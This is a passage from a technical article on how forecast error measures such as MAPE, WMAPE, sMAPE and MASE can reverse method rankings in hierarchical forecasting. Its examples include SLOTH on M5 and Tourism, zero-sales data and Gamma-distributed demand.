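| State | 3 | 5.81 | 4.98 | 5.75 | 4.90 |
| Store | 10 | 6.47 | 5.76 | 6.70 | 5.95 |
| Category in store | 30 | 8.77 | 8.51 | 8.65 | 7.95 |
| Department in store | 70 | 13.21 | 13.74 | 10.50 | 10.40 |

For MAPE, each level counts by its number of series:

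$$\text{SLOTH: } \frac{1(3.23) + 3(5.81) + 10(6.47) + 30(8.77) + 70(13.21)}{114} \approx 11.17$$

$$\text{ARIMA: } \frac{1(2.59) + 3(4.98) + 10(5.76) + 30(8.51) + 70(13.74)}{114} \approx 11.34$$

For the pooled WMAPE, the five levels count equally:

$$\text{SLOTH: } \frac{3.25 + 5.75 + 6.70 + 8.65 + 10.50}{5} = 6.97 \qquad \text{ARIMA: } \frac{2.55 + 4.90 + 5.95 + 7.95 + 10.40}{5} = 6.35$$

All four results are within 0.03 points of the published totals.

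SLOTH has the lower MAPE only on the departments, where it leads by 0.53 points. Its MAPE is higher on each of the four levels above, by 0.26 to 0.83 points. The departments have 61% of the weight in the overall MAPE, so SLOTH's lead there lowers its overall MAPE by 0.33 points relative to the other method, while the four higher levels raise it by only 0.16. SLOTH's deficit is largest on the states, which are three of the 114 series.

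The match with the published totals is reassuring, because the formulas in the paper are faulty. With $y$ and $\hat{y}$ as the two values under comparison, Zhou and colleagues print

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i}\left|\frac{y^i - \hat{y}^i}{\hat{y}^i}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{w-MAPE} = \sum_{i}\frac{\hat{y}^i\,|y^i - \hat{y}^i|}{\sum_{j}\hat{y}^j}$$

The paper's MAPE formula divides by $\hat{y}$. In most of the paper $\hat{y}$ is the forecast, so the formula would divide by the forecast instead of the actual value. In the appendix on scheduling, $\hat{y}$ is the actual value, which would make the formula the usual one. The weighted formula is wrong under both readings because it applies the weights to errors in units instead of percentage errors. Its result for M5 would be a number of items sold.

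The figures in the tables are clearly percentages. The top level has only one series, so its MAPE and WMAPE should be almost the same, and they are. For ARIMA on Tourism, the printed weighted figure of 1.58%, multiplied by the four levels, is 6.32%, which is exactly the top level's MAPE. The tables don't show whether the errors were divided by actual values or by forecasts, because coherent forecasts, like actual values, have the same total on every level, so the level weights in the pooled WMAPE are equal either way.

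The totals of most other methods also match their level errors, with small discrepancies. The exception is N-BEATS, another neural network, for which the totals of both versions disagree with the level errors on all three data sets. On Tourism, the level errors of the projected version imply a MAPE of 43.8%, but the published total is 33.0%. The level errors and the totals may come from different runs. Neither version of N-BEATS is involved in the reversal on M5.

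### Either change of weights is enough

The level errors also make it possible to change the weights between levels and the weights within a level one at a time.

| Weight between levels | Weight within a level | SLOTH(Opt) | ARIMA, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of series | Equal (this is MAPE) | **11.17%** | 11.34% |
| Equal | Equal | 7.50% | **7.12%** |
| By number of series | By volume | 9.49% | **9.15%** |
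| Equal | By volume (this is pooled WMAPE) | 6.97% | **6.35%** |

If the five levels are weighted equally, ARIMA ranks ahead of SLOTH, even when every series within a level still counts the same. SLOTH leads only at the department level, which then has 20% of the weight, and trails at the other four.

Weighting by volume within each level also puts ARIMA ahead overall, even if the departments keep 61% of the weight. It lowers ARIMA's error on the departments from 13.74% to 10.40%, but SLOTH's only from 13.21% to 10.50%. SLOTH's unweighted advantage must therefore come from departments that sell little, or from days on which they sell little. ARIMA's 0.10-point lead after weighting is small enough to call a tie, but a tie leaves SLOTH with no advantage on the departments to offset its losses on the other levels.

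Zhou and colleagues say the ranking changes because the bottom level contributes more to MAPE and the higher levels contribute more to weighted MAPE. This is correct, but it covers only the weights between levels. On M5, the unequal size of the departments would have reversed the ranking even if those weights had stayed the same.

On Tourism, by contrast, the ranking of two methods reverses only when the weights between levels and the weights within them both change. SLOTH(Proj) has a MAPE of 27.8%, compared with 29.5% for PERMBU-MinT, a statistical method that forecasts a range of outcomes. On weighted MAPE, SLOTH(Proj) has the higher error, at 11.0% compared with 10.6%. If all levels count equally, as do the series within each level, SLOTH(Proj) still has the lower error, at 18.1% compared with 18.6%. It also has the lower error, at 14.4% compared with 14.7%, if series are weighted by volume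 within each level but the levels keep the weights MAPE gives them.

### When a ranking can reverse

Take two methods, A and B, and let $d_l$ be A's error on level $l$ minus B's. If a measure gives level $l$ the weight $w_l$, then A ranks ahead when

$$\sum_{l} w_l\,d_l < 0$$

Suppose a second measure weights the same level errors by $v_l$ instead of $w_l$. The ranking reverses if $\sum_l w_l d_l$ and $\sum_l v_l d_l$ have opposite signs. This can happen only if A has the lower error on some levels and the higher error on others.

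The common case is a method that wins at the bottom and loses above. If A leads by $a$ on the bottom level and trails by an average of $b$ on the levels above it, A ranks ahead when the weight of the bottom level is greater than

$$\frac{b}{a + b}$$

On M5, SLOTH(Opt) leads ARIMA by $a$ = 0.53 points on the departments. With equal weights on the four upper levels, it trails there by an average of $b$ = 0.61 points. The departments would then need 54% of the total weight for SLOTH to match ARIMA, but they have 20%. MAPE puts most of the upper levels' weight on the categories within stores, where SLOTH trails least, so $b$ falls to 0.41 points. The departments then need 44% of the total weight and have 61%, so SLOTH ranks ahead of ARIMA.

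The threshold also shows how much the result depends on the number of bottom series. If the average errors stayed the same, halving the number of departments in the stores would leave SLOTH practically level with ARIMA on MAPE, and dividing the stores into more departments would increase its lead.

Between MAPE and the pooled WMAPE, the level errors change along with the weights. The full condition for A to win on MAPE and lose on the pooled WMAPE is

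$$\sum_{l}\frac{n_l}{n}\,d_l^{\,\text{MAPE}} < 0 < \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} d_l^{\,\text{WMAPE}}$$

where $n_l/n$ and $1/L$ are the level weights in the two measures. To rule out a reversal, A has to be ahead on every level in both level MAPE and level WMAPE. A lead on every level in MAPE alone is not enough, since volume weights within a level can turn it into a deficit.

### Why the winner stays the same on Tourism and Labour

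The two measures divide the weight on Tourism about as differently as on M5. For bottom-up ARIMA, the levels contribute these shares of the total error:

| Level of Tourism | Series | Share of MAPE | Share of pooled WMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 1 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 3 | 28 | 26% | 30% |
| 4 (bottom) | 56 | 72% | 37% |

The bottom level accounts for almost three quarters of ARIMA's MAPE but only slightly more than a third of its weighted MAPE. The share from the top two levels rises from under 2% to a third.

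Yet SLOTH(BU) ranks first on both measures, with a MAPE of 25.8% and a weighted MAPE of 9.9%. Of the 11 methods with published level errors, it has the lowest error on both measures at all four levels, so it would rank first among them however the levels were weighted. The same is true on Labour of SLOTH(Opt), which ranks first with a MAPE of 3.3% and a weighted MAPE of 1.8%.

The measures also disagree further down the rankings on these data sets. On Labour, ARIMA has a MAPE of 4.67% with bottom-up forecasting and 4.95% with ERM, a reconciliation method that learns from past errors how to combine the forecasts. On weighted MAPE, ERM has the lower error, at 4.02% compared with 4.57% for bottom-up. The paper does not report ERM's errors at each level, so we cannot tell whether the weights between levels or within them cause this reversal.

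The 20 methods form 190 pairs on each data set. MAPE and weighted MAPE rank 18 of those pairs differently on M5, 17 on Tourism and 6 on Labour, which is 7% overall. Half of the differences on M5 are between the three versions of SLOTH and the three methods that overtake them. Some of the others involve gaps in error so small that they could disappear if the methods were run again.

### A larger reversal between two averages called MAPE

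The 2024 paper on GMP-AR contains a reversal with much wider gaps. Its hierarchies are made of time periods. For electricity use, Zhou and colleagues forecast each whole day, its four six-hour blocks and its 24 hours. They describe their overall MAPE as an average across all forecasts in the hierarchy, but their figures show that it is a plain average of the three level MAPEs, which gives the single daily forecast as much weight as the 24 hourly ones combined.

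| | Forecasts per day | GMP-AR | ARIMA, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 36.1% | 8.2% |
| Six-hour block | 4 | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Hour | 24 | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Average with equal levels, as published | | 21.6% | 13.2% |
| Average by number of forecasts | | 15.5% | 17.7% |

ARIMA clearly wins on the published average, and the authors report that their method lost. If every forecast counted equally, as in the usual MAPE, GMP-AR would win. GMP-AR's published average has a reported spread of only 0.3 points between runs, so randomness in training cannot explain either gap.

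The daily figure for GMP-AR is hard to believe, however. Its forecasts are coherent, so the percentage error for a day cannot exceed the volume-weighted average of its four blocks' errors. For daily errors to average 36% while block errors average 14%, customers would have to use most of their electricity in whichever block had the worst forecast, day after day. Every neural network in the comparison has a daily error above 35%, including those that add up their hourly forecasts, and every statistical method has one below 9%. It seems more likely that the study scored the two groups differently at the daily level than that their accuracy really differed this way.

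If the daily figure is wrong, GMP-AR may not have lost, because that figure has a weight of one third in the published average. In an average over all 29 forecasts, its weight would have been about 3%, and the error would hardly have affected the ranking.

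## What goes wrong when actual values are near zero

The bottom series in the M5 comparison are whole departments, so their sales are rarely near zero. Many retail hierarchies go down to single products in single shops, where days without a sale are common. MAPE is undefined on those days because it divides by actual sales.

### Dividing by zero and by almost zero

If a shop sells nothing on a day when the forecast was 2, the percentage error is 2/0, which is infinite or undefined. If the forecast was also 0, the error is 0/0, which is undefined even though the forecast was perfect. One such day leaves the whole MAPE without a value.

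A small actual value gives an answer, but an unstable one. Suppose 99 of 100 forecasts are off by 10%, and the last is 5 against an actual value of 0.1. Its error is 4.9 units, or 4,900%, and

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{99 \times 10\% + 4{,}900\%}{100} = 58.9\%$$

That one forecast accounts for 83% of the total. If the actual value had been 0.01, the error would have been less than 0.1 units larger, but MAPE would have been 509%. A rival method that was off by 50% on the 99 ordinary forecasts and exactly right on the tiny one would have a MAPE of 49.5% and rank ahead of the original method. If the 99 ordinary actual values were 100 each, WMAPE would be about 10% for the original method and 50% for the rival.

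When sales are counted in whole units, the smallest nonzero actual is 1, and each unit of error then adds 100 percentage points to the percentage error. Sales measured in kilograms or thousands of euros can fall between zero and one, where each unit of error adds more than 100 points.

Seasonal series have a milder form of the problem even if they never reach zero. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that percentage measures understate missed peaks and overstate noise in the low season. If an ice cream sells 1,000 units in July and 10 in January, a miss of 10 units is a 1% error in July and a 100% error in January.

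Percentage errors also need a true zero, a point at which there is none of the quantity. Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, gives temperature as a case where they make no sense. Suppose two days are at 1°C and 20°C. Forecaster X is off by 1°C on the cold day and right on the warm day, while forecaster Y is right on the cold day and off by 5°C on the warm day. In Celsius, X has a MAPE of 50% and Y has 12.5%. In Fahrenheit, the days are at 33.8 and 68 degrees, and the ranking reverses, with MAPEs of 2.7% for X and 6.6% for Y. WMAPE also changes with the temperature scale, but X ranks first on both scales because WMAPE divides each forecaster's total error by the same sum of actual values.

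### Three ordinary series

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed how easily these failures occur in real data. At the time most textbooks recommended MAPE, and it had been the main measure in the M-competition, an influential comparison of forecasting methods published in 1982. They took three series:

- monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, which include zeros and negative values
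- monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, which include zeros
- series N0472 from the later M3 competition, in which some consecutive values are equal.

They forecast each one with four simple methods: the historical mean, the naive method (which repeats the latest value), exponential smoothing, and Holt's method (which adds a trend to the smoothing). Their results tables contain many infinite and undefined entries.

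The trouble with N0472 came from a different group of measures, which divide each error by the naive method's error in the same period. The naive error is zero when a value repeats, so these measures can divide by zero even if the data contain no zeros.

Of the measures in the tables, only the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler were proposing, could be used on all three series. They stressed that the series were not unusual. The same year, Hyndman (2006) made the case for MASE to practitioners whose products have many periods without demand, in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*.

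### Why a hierarchy makes it worse

Zeros are most common at the bottom of a hierarchy and disappear as the series add up. Suppose a shop has 100 products in ten groups of ten, and each product independently sells nothing on half of all days. A whole group sells nothing with a probability of

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

or about once in three years. Real products are not independent, since a closed shop sells none of them, but the direction is the same. MAPE has a value for the groups and the total on almost any day, and for only about half of the products. Yet the products are 100 of the 111 series, so they should have 90% of MAPE's weight.

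Zeros can remain common even after many products are added together. In the Cdiscount data, almost half of the weekly figures for categories of about 200 products each were zero. The software company Blue Yonder argues in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty* that forecasts increasingly concern small quantities for one product, location and day, and that MAPE values at that level are extremely hard to judge. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), every intermittent series contained a zero, so MAPE was undefined for all of them.

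### The usual repairs

Forecasters have several ways to calculate MAPE when some actual values are zero or near zero. Each changes how much certain errors count and can therefore change how the forecasting methods rank.

The crudest repair is to drop the periods with zero sales, and Kolassa reports that some forecasting software does this. A method can then forecast 100 or 1,000 sales on a day that has none without raising its measured error. Dropping periods also changes the weights. In the shop with 100 products, about 50 product forecasts remain on a typical day, along with those for the ten groups and the total, so the bottom level's weight falls from 90% to 82%. Within that level, a product that sells on 90 days out of 100 counts nine times as much as one that sells on ten.

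Adding a small constant to the denominator keeps every period, but the result then depends heavily on the size of the constant. The *mean_absolute_percentage_error* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, replaces a zero denominator with an extremely small number. Its documentation gives an example with actual values of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and forecasts of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The result is about 113 trillion, on a scale where 1 means 100%. The WMAPE of the same four forecasts is 12.5%.

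Adding a larger constant to the denominator gives more reasonable numbers, but the choice of constant can change which method ranks first. Suppose a product sells 0 units one day and 10 the next. Method V forecasts 1 and 10, and method W forecasts 0 and 5. With a constant of 1, V's only error is 1/1, or 100%, and W's is 5/11, or 45%, so W ranks first. With a constant of 5, V's error is 1/5, or 20%, and W's is 5/15, or 33%, so V does. The two methods tie at 2.5. The constant is also in the units of the series, so a value that suits sales in bottles will not suit sales in crates.

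Capping replaces every percentage error above some limit with that limit. With a cap of 100%, forecasts of 2 and 200 both count as 100% errors when the actual value is 1. Trimming removes the most extreme errors from the average. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, object that both methods introduce a bias, because percentage errors have a long tail on one side only.

The symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, divides by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

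$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{200\%\,|A_i - F_i|}{|A_i| + |F_i|}$$

No single error in symmetric MAPE can exceed 200%, so errors don't become enormous when actual values are just above zero. But if the actual value is zero, the error is $200\% \times F_i/F_i$, so every positive forecast $F_i$ scores exactly 200%, whether it is 0.01 or 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, the result is still 0/0. An early version had no absolute values in the denominator, so Hyndman and Koehler could get a negative "absolute" error. With an actual value of −3 and a forecast of 1, that version gives −400%.

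Despite its name, symmetric MAPE also treats forecasts that are too high and too low differently. Against an actual of 100, a forecast of 110 has a symmetric error of 9.5% and a forecast of 90 has one of 10.5%. The measure therefore favours forecasts that are slightly too high, whereas MAPE favours low ones. A modified version described in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* adds 0.1 to the denominator and never lets it fall below 0.6. A correct forecast of zero then has an error of 0, but on a day without sales a forecast of 1 still scores 182% and a forecast of 8 scores 198%.

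Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, replaced the percentage with an angle. In a right-angled triangle whose horizontal side is the actual value and whose vertical side is the error, the percentage error is the slope of the third side. Their measure, the mean arctangent absolute percentage error, averages the angle of that slope instead:

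$$\text{MAAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\arctan\frac{|A_i - F_i|}{|A_i|}$$

The slope has no upper limit, but the angle cannot exceed a right angle, about 1.57 radians. In the example with 99 errors of 10% and one of 4,900%, the large error raises MAAPE only from 0.100 to 0.114. For small errors the angle nearly equals the percentage error, so forecasts of ordinary values count almost as they do in MAPE. When the actual value is zero, however, every positive forecast produces a right angle, so MAAPE again does not depend on the size of the forecast.

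### Two repairs, two winners

Actual values near zero can affect how forecasting methods rank. For example, a product sells 0, 0, 10 and 10 units over four days. Method T forecasts 8 every day. Method U forecasts 1 on each day without sales and 6 on each of the other two.

| Measure | T | U |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | undefined | undefined |
| MAPE without the zero days | **20%** | 40% |
| MAPE with errors capped at 100% | **60%** | 70% |
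| sMAPE | **111%** | 125% |
| MAAPE | **0.88** | 0.98 |
| MAPE with 1 added to each denominator | 409% | **68%** |
| WMAPE | 100% | **50%** |

T ranks ahead on every measure that leaves out the zero days or gives both methods the same penalty for them. Four of T's results would be unchanged if it had forecast 800 on each of those days instead of 8. U ranks ahead when the measure takes the size of those errors into account. A planner who ordered according to T's forecasts would have had 16 units too many over the two zero days, compared with 2 using U's.

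Davydenko and Fildes found the same kind of disagreement in real data. They used 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products of a consumer goods manufacturer to test whether experts' revisions improved a statistical system's forecasts. The table covers the forecasts that the experts changed.

| Measure | Statistical forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | **47.9%** | 56.9% |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | **34.5%** | 37.2% |
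| Median percentage error | 25.0% | **20.0%** |
| Error relative to the series mean | **0.36** | 0.37 |
| Error relative to the series mean, 5% trimmed | 0.33 | **0.31** |

Trimming and taking the median both reduce the effect of extreme percentage errors, but the statistical forecasts score better on the trimmed MAPE and the revised forecasts score better on the median. The revised forecasts were typically closer to the actual values but had more very large percentage errors. Trimming removed a few percent of observations, which had contributed more than a third of the revised forecasts' MAPE, but it was light enough to leave many very large errors in. The median is unaffected by the size of those errors.

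Zeros were rare in these data, so low but positive sales were enough to cause the conflict. Davydenko and Fildes point out that large percentage errors need not be harmful, since they often mean only that sales were low. They prefer a measure that compares each product's average error in units under the two forecasts, and by that measure the revisions improved accuracy by 10%.

### What WMAPE avoids and what it does not

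WMAPE divides total error by total sales, so it stays defined when some days have no sales, and errors on those days count as much as errors on any other day. In the four-day example, T's two forecasts of 8 on days without sales add 16 units to its total error.

This protection depends on how much data is pooled. A pooled WMAPE for a whole retail hierarchy is undefined only if nothing sells anywhere, but a separate WMAPE for each product is undefined for any product that sells nothing during the test, and one such product leaves the average of the ratios undefined. Very low sales can also make the ratio very large. If a product sells one unit in 28 days and the forecast is half a unit every day, the errors add up to 14 units and the WMAPE is 1,400%. Studies that average one ratio per series, such as those of the London deliveries and the car maker, are more exposed to both problems than studies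 that use a pooled ratio.

The denominator of WMAPE can also be close to zero when a series changes sign. Suppose a business makes a profit of €100,000 one month and a loss of €98,000 the next, and each forecast is off by €5,000. The absolute errors add up to €10,000 and the net profit is €2,000, so WMAPE is 500%. Using absolute values in the denominator reduces it to about 5%, but the levels of the hierarchy may then no longer be weighted equally.

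WMAPE has a different weakness, which comes from its weighting. Suppose a shop has one product that sells 10,000 units and 50 products that sell 2 units each. The forecast for the large product is off by 2%, and the forecast for each of the others is zero. The total error is 200 + 100 units on sales of 10,100, so WMAPE is only 3.0%, although a manager who ordered by these forecasts would leave 50 of the 51 products out of stock. MAPE is 98%, which is a more useful warning here, because it divides each product's error by that product's own sales, however small.

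An error measure that is always defined may still rank forecasting methods wrongly. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) reports that almost all known error measures do this on some intermittent series.

### MASE has a denominator too

MASE takes its denominator from the past instead of from the period under test. For each series, let $s$ be the average absolute change from one period to the next in the $T$ past values that the method had available:

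$$s = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|A_t - A_{t-1}| \qquad\qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i - F_i|}{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the value of $s$ for the series that forecast $i$ belongs to. Since the naive method repeats the latest value, $s$ is its average error over the past data. If a product sold 0, 3, 0, 0, 5 and 0 units, the changes are 3, 3, 0, 5 and 5, and $s$ is 3.2. A later error of 2 units then counts as 0.63, whether or not the product sold anything that day. A MASE below 1 means that the method's errors are smaller than the naive method's past errors. For seasonal data, analysts often compare with the same season a cycle earlier.

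Hyndman and Koehler considered MASE the best measure available. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (2015) supported this view by showing that MASE, unlike several other measures, fits the standard statistical tests of whether two methods are equally accurate.

The denominator of MASE, $s$, is zero only if all the past values are equal, but it can be very small. If a product sold a single unit in the middle of 100 days, only two of the 99 daily changes are nonzero, so $s$ is 2/99, or about 0.02. An error of one unit then counts as 49.5. Products like this are at the bottom of a hierarchy, and the bottom level gets most of the weight in a plain average of MASE, as it does with MAPE.

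*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, September 2026) compared 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained neural models, on recent data that accidentally included an extreme case. One group of 47 hourly electricity series included hydropower output for a Danish price area that has no hydropower. That series was almost constant, and it raised the group's mean MASE to the order of a million for two neural models, which implies a MASE of around 50 million for that series. Without it, the group means for all 13 methods lie between 1.05 and 1.44.

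The study's main comparison still held because it ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks. A method could place no lower than thirteenth on any one of the 47 series, however large its error, and the conclusion for the group was the same with and without the hydropower series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi now drop any series with fewer than three distinct values in the past data. That rule would not exclude every slow-selling product, since one that sold 0, 1 or 2 units a day has three distinct values even if it sold nothing on almost every day.

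Averaging error ratios can also mislead when no denominator is small. Davydenko and Fildes give the example of a method whose error is half the naive method's on one series and double it on another. The average of 1/2 and 2 is 1.25, so the method looks worse than the naive forecast, although its gain and loss are proportionally equal. They recommend a geometric mean, which gives 1. But under a geometric mean, a method that is perfect on one series scores 0 overall, however poor its other forecasts are. Average ranks avoid this problem but ignore how large the errors are, so a method that is slightly better on 46 series and disastrous on one would still rank first.

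## Which forecast each measure rewards, and what happens when forecasts are added up

Error measures can rank forecasts differently even when every actual value is well above zero, because different forecasts minimize them. On average, squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the possible sales values. MAE and WMAPE are lowest at the median, and MAPE at a value that is usually below both. Means add up across a hierarchy, but medians and the values that minimize MAPE generally do not. Forecasts that are best for each series separately may therefore be incoherent, meaning that they do not add up to the forecast for the total, and summing them can produce a very poor forecast of that total.

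### One number for a range of outcomes

Suppose a product will sell 1, 2 or 3 units tomorrow with equal probability. The table gives the average error of three possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 | **38.9%** |
| 2 | **0.67** | **0.67** | 44.4% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 83.3% |

The forecast of 2, which is both the mean and the median, has the lowest squared and absolute errors. MAPE is lowest for a forecast of 1, the smallest amount the product can sell.

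*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general theory. The mean of the future value's probability distribution minimises the expected squared error. The median, which has half of the probability on each side, minimises the expected absolute error. If a forecast is below the median, raising it slightly brings it closer to the actual value more than half of the time, so the average absolute error falls until the forecast reaches the median. WMAPE also rewards the median, because it always ranks methods in the same order as the mean absolute error (MAE).

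For MAPE, the expected error of a forecast $x$ is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{|x-y|}{y}\,f(y)\,dy = \int_0^\infty |x-y|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary absolute error with $f(y)/y$ in place of $f(y)$. The best forecast is therefore the median of the distribution whose density is proportional to $f(y)/y$. Gneiting calls it the median of order −1, or (−1)-median. In the example, dividing the three equal probabilities by 1, 2 and 3 and rescaling them gives 55%, 27% and 18%. The value 1 now has more than half of the probability, so it is the median.

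Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual value has the opposite effect and rewards high forecasts. The best forecast is then the median of a distribution with density proportional to $y f(y)$, which gives more weight to large values. Under one reading, the MAPE formula printed in the SLOTH paper divides by the forecast.

### Why MAPE rewards low forecasts

Dividing the density by $y$ moves probability towards small values, so the (−1)-median cannot be higher than the ordinary median. Percentage errors show the same asymmetry, since a non-negative forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. A method can therefore reduce its MAPE by forecasting low to avoid the largest errors.

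The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the future value is. For a bell-shaped distribution well above zero, the (−1)-median is below the mean by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the relative standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, the best forecast by MAPE is about 1% below the mean, and if it is 20%, about 4% below. This hardly matters for a retailer's total sales. For a single product in a single shop, the standard deviation can be as large as the mean, which makes the effect severe.

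Gneiting shows an extreme case in a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. The values average 1 in the long run but are often close to zero. A statistician who knows how the data are generated forecasts the true mean for each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. MAPE is a ratio here, so 1 means 100%.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | MAPE |
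|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | **14,000** |

The pessimist ranks first on both MAE and MAPE with a constant forecast of one twentieth of the average value. The statistician could have won on MAE by forecasting the median, which is about 0.455 times the mean in this simulation and gives an MAE of 0.86. No forecast is best on MAPE, because moving any positive forecast closer to zero lowers its MAPE. A forecast of one ten-billionth has a MAPE of 1.00.

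Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know in advance either the error measure or the summary they should report, such as the mean. Some studies already match their forecasts to the measure. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) forecasts a whole distribution for each item's daily sales, then uses its median to calculate MAE and its (−1)-median to calculate MAPE, so one model gives two different forecasts for the same day.

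The error measure affects which method ranks best even if nobody adjusts the forecasts to suit it. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) points out that choosing between finished forecasts by MAE favours those closer to the median. On intermittent series, a forecast of zero is then among the most accurate. Suppose a product sells one unit on 40% of days and nothing on the others. Its median is zero. A constant forecast of zero has a WMAPE of 100%, compared with 120% for a forecast of the mean, 0.4. For 100 such products, the zero forecasts add up to zero, although the products sell 40 units on an average day.

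### Three best forecasts for one product

An example from Kolassa's *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) shows how far apart the best forecasts can be for a skewed distribution. Demand follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, written Gamma(2,1), which has the density

$$f(y) = y\,e^{-y}, \qquad y > 0$$

About four fifths of the values are between 0.5 and 4, and there are occasional large ones. The best forecasts are:

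- **Squared error:** the mean, which is 2.
- **MAE and WMAPE:** the median $m$, which solves $(1+m)e^{-m} = 1/2$ and is about 1.678.
- **MAPE:** the (−1)-median. Dividing the density by $y$ leaves $e^{-y}$, an exponential distribution, whose median is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

A forecaster judged by MAPE should therefore forecast about a third of average demand, even though demand will exceed that forecast 85% of the time.

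### A hundred products and their total

Kolassa applies these forecasts to a hierarchy of two series and their sum. The calculation below, which is not in that commentary, extends the example to 100 independent series, each with Gamma(2,1) demand, and their total. Each of the 100 series gets the same forecast $c$, so the bottom-up forecast of the total is $100c$.

For one bottom series, the expected absolute error and the expected percentage error are

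$$E|Y-c| = c - 2 + 2(2+c)e^{-c} \qquad\qquad E\,\frac{|Y-c|}{Y} = c - 1 + 2e^{-c}$$

The bottom level's WMAPE is the absolute error divided by the mean, which is 2. The total follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14.

| Forecast for each series | Forecast of the total | MAPE, all 101 series | WMAPE, bottom level | Error on the total | Pooled WMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
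| 0.693 | 69 | **69%** | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| 1.678 | 168 | 104% | **53%** | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 200 | 126% | 54% | **6%** | **30%** |

The three measures that cover more than one series each rank a different forecast best: 0.693 for MAPE, 1.678 for the bottom level's WMAPE, and 2 for the pooled WMAPE. The forecast of 2 gets the total almost exactly right but has the worst MAPE of the three, while the forecast of 0.693 misses 65% of total sales and has the best.

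The reason is that bias adds up across series, while random errors cancel. Suppose each of $N$ independent series has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and every forecast is too low by $b$. Relative to total sales,

$$\text{bias of the total} = \frac{Nb}{N\mu} = \frac{b}{\mu} \qquad\qquad \text{random variation of the total} = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\sigma}{N\mu} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{N}}$$

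As a percentage of the mean, the bias stays the same however many series are added up, but the random variation shrinks. For a single series in the example, the random variation is 71% of the mean, which hides a bias of 16%. For the total of 100 series, the random variation is 7%, so bias makes up nearly all of the error in the forecast of 168.

The median beats the mean by 1.5 percentage points of WMAPE at the bottom level but loses by more than 10 on the total. The total has half of the weight in the pooled WMAPE, so the mean ranks first on that measure. In MAPE, the total has a weight of 1/101, far too little to offset the advantage of low forecasts at the bottom level.

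This result depends on the number of series and on their independence. With two series beneath the total, the median would still have the lower pooled WMAPE. With four, the median and the mean are almost level, and with five or more, the mean has the lower WMAPE. If all 100 products rose and fell together, as they might with the weather, their errors would not cancel. The total would have the same percentage error as a single product, and the median would also rank first on the pooled WMAPE.

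The disagreement comes almost entirely from the bottom level. If a forecaster predicted the total directly, the best forecast would be 200 by squared error, 199.7 by MAE and 198.7 by MAPE, differences too small for a planner to notice. But the best forecasts of the bottom series by MAPE add up to only 69.3.

### Means add up and medians do not

Kolassa uses this difference to argue against judging coherent forecasts by MAPE, and usually also against MAE, WMAPE and MASE. The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, whether or not the series are related, but the same is not always true of medians or (−1)-medians. So if a forecaster finds the best forecast by MAPE for each series in a hierarchy, the lower-level forecasts will almost never sum to the upper-level ones.

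Kolassa calculates the best forecasts for two series with Gamma(2,1) demand and for their total, under three correlations. The results for correlated series come from a million simulated pairs.

| Measure | Sum of the two best forecasts | Best total forecast, correlation −0.66 | Best total forecast, no correlation | Best total forecast, correlation 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
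| MAE | 3.356 | 3.828 | 3.672 | 3.420 |
| MAPE | 1.386 | 3.556 | 2.674 | 1.667 |

With a negative correlation, demand for one product tends to be high when demand for the other is low, so the total, its median and its (−1)-median all stay closer to 4. With a positive correlation, the total behaves more like a single series of twice the size, and the gaps narrow. By MAPE, the best forecast of the total ranges from 1.2 to 2.6 times the sum of the separate forecasts.

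If the two products always sold the same amount as each other, their total would be twice the sales of either one, and the best forecasts would add up under every measure. Kolassa's statement that MAPE-optimal forecasts are never coherent is therefore slightly too strong, but it holds for practically any real hierarchy.

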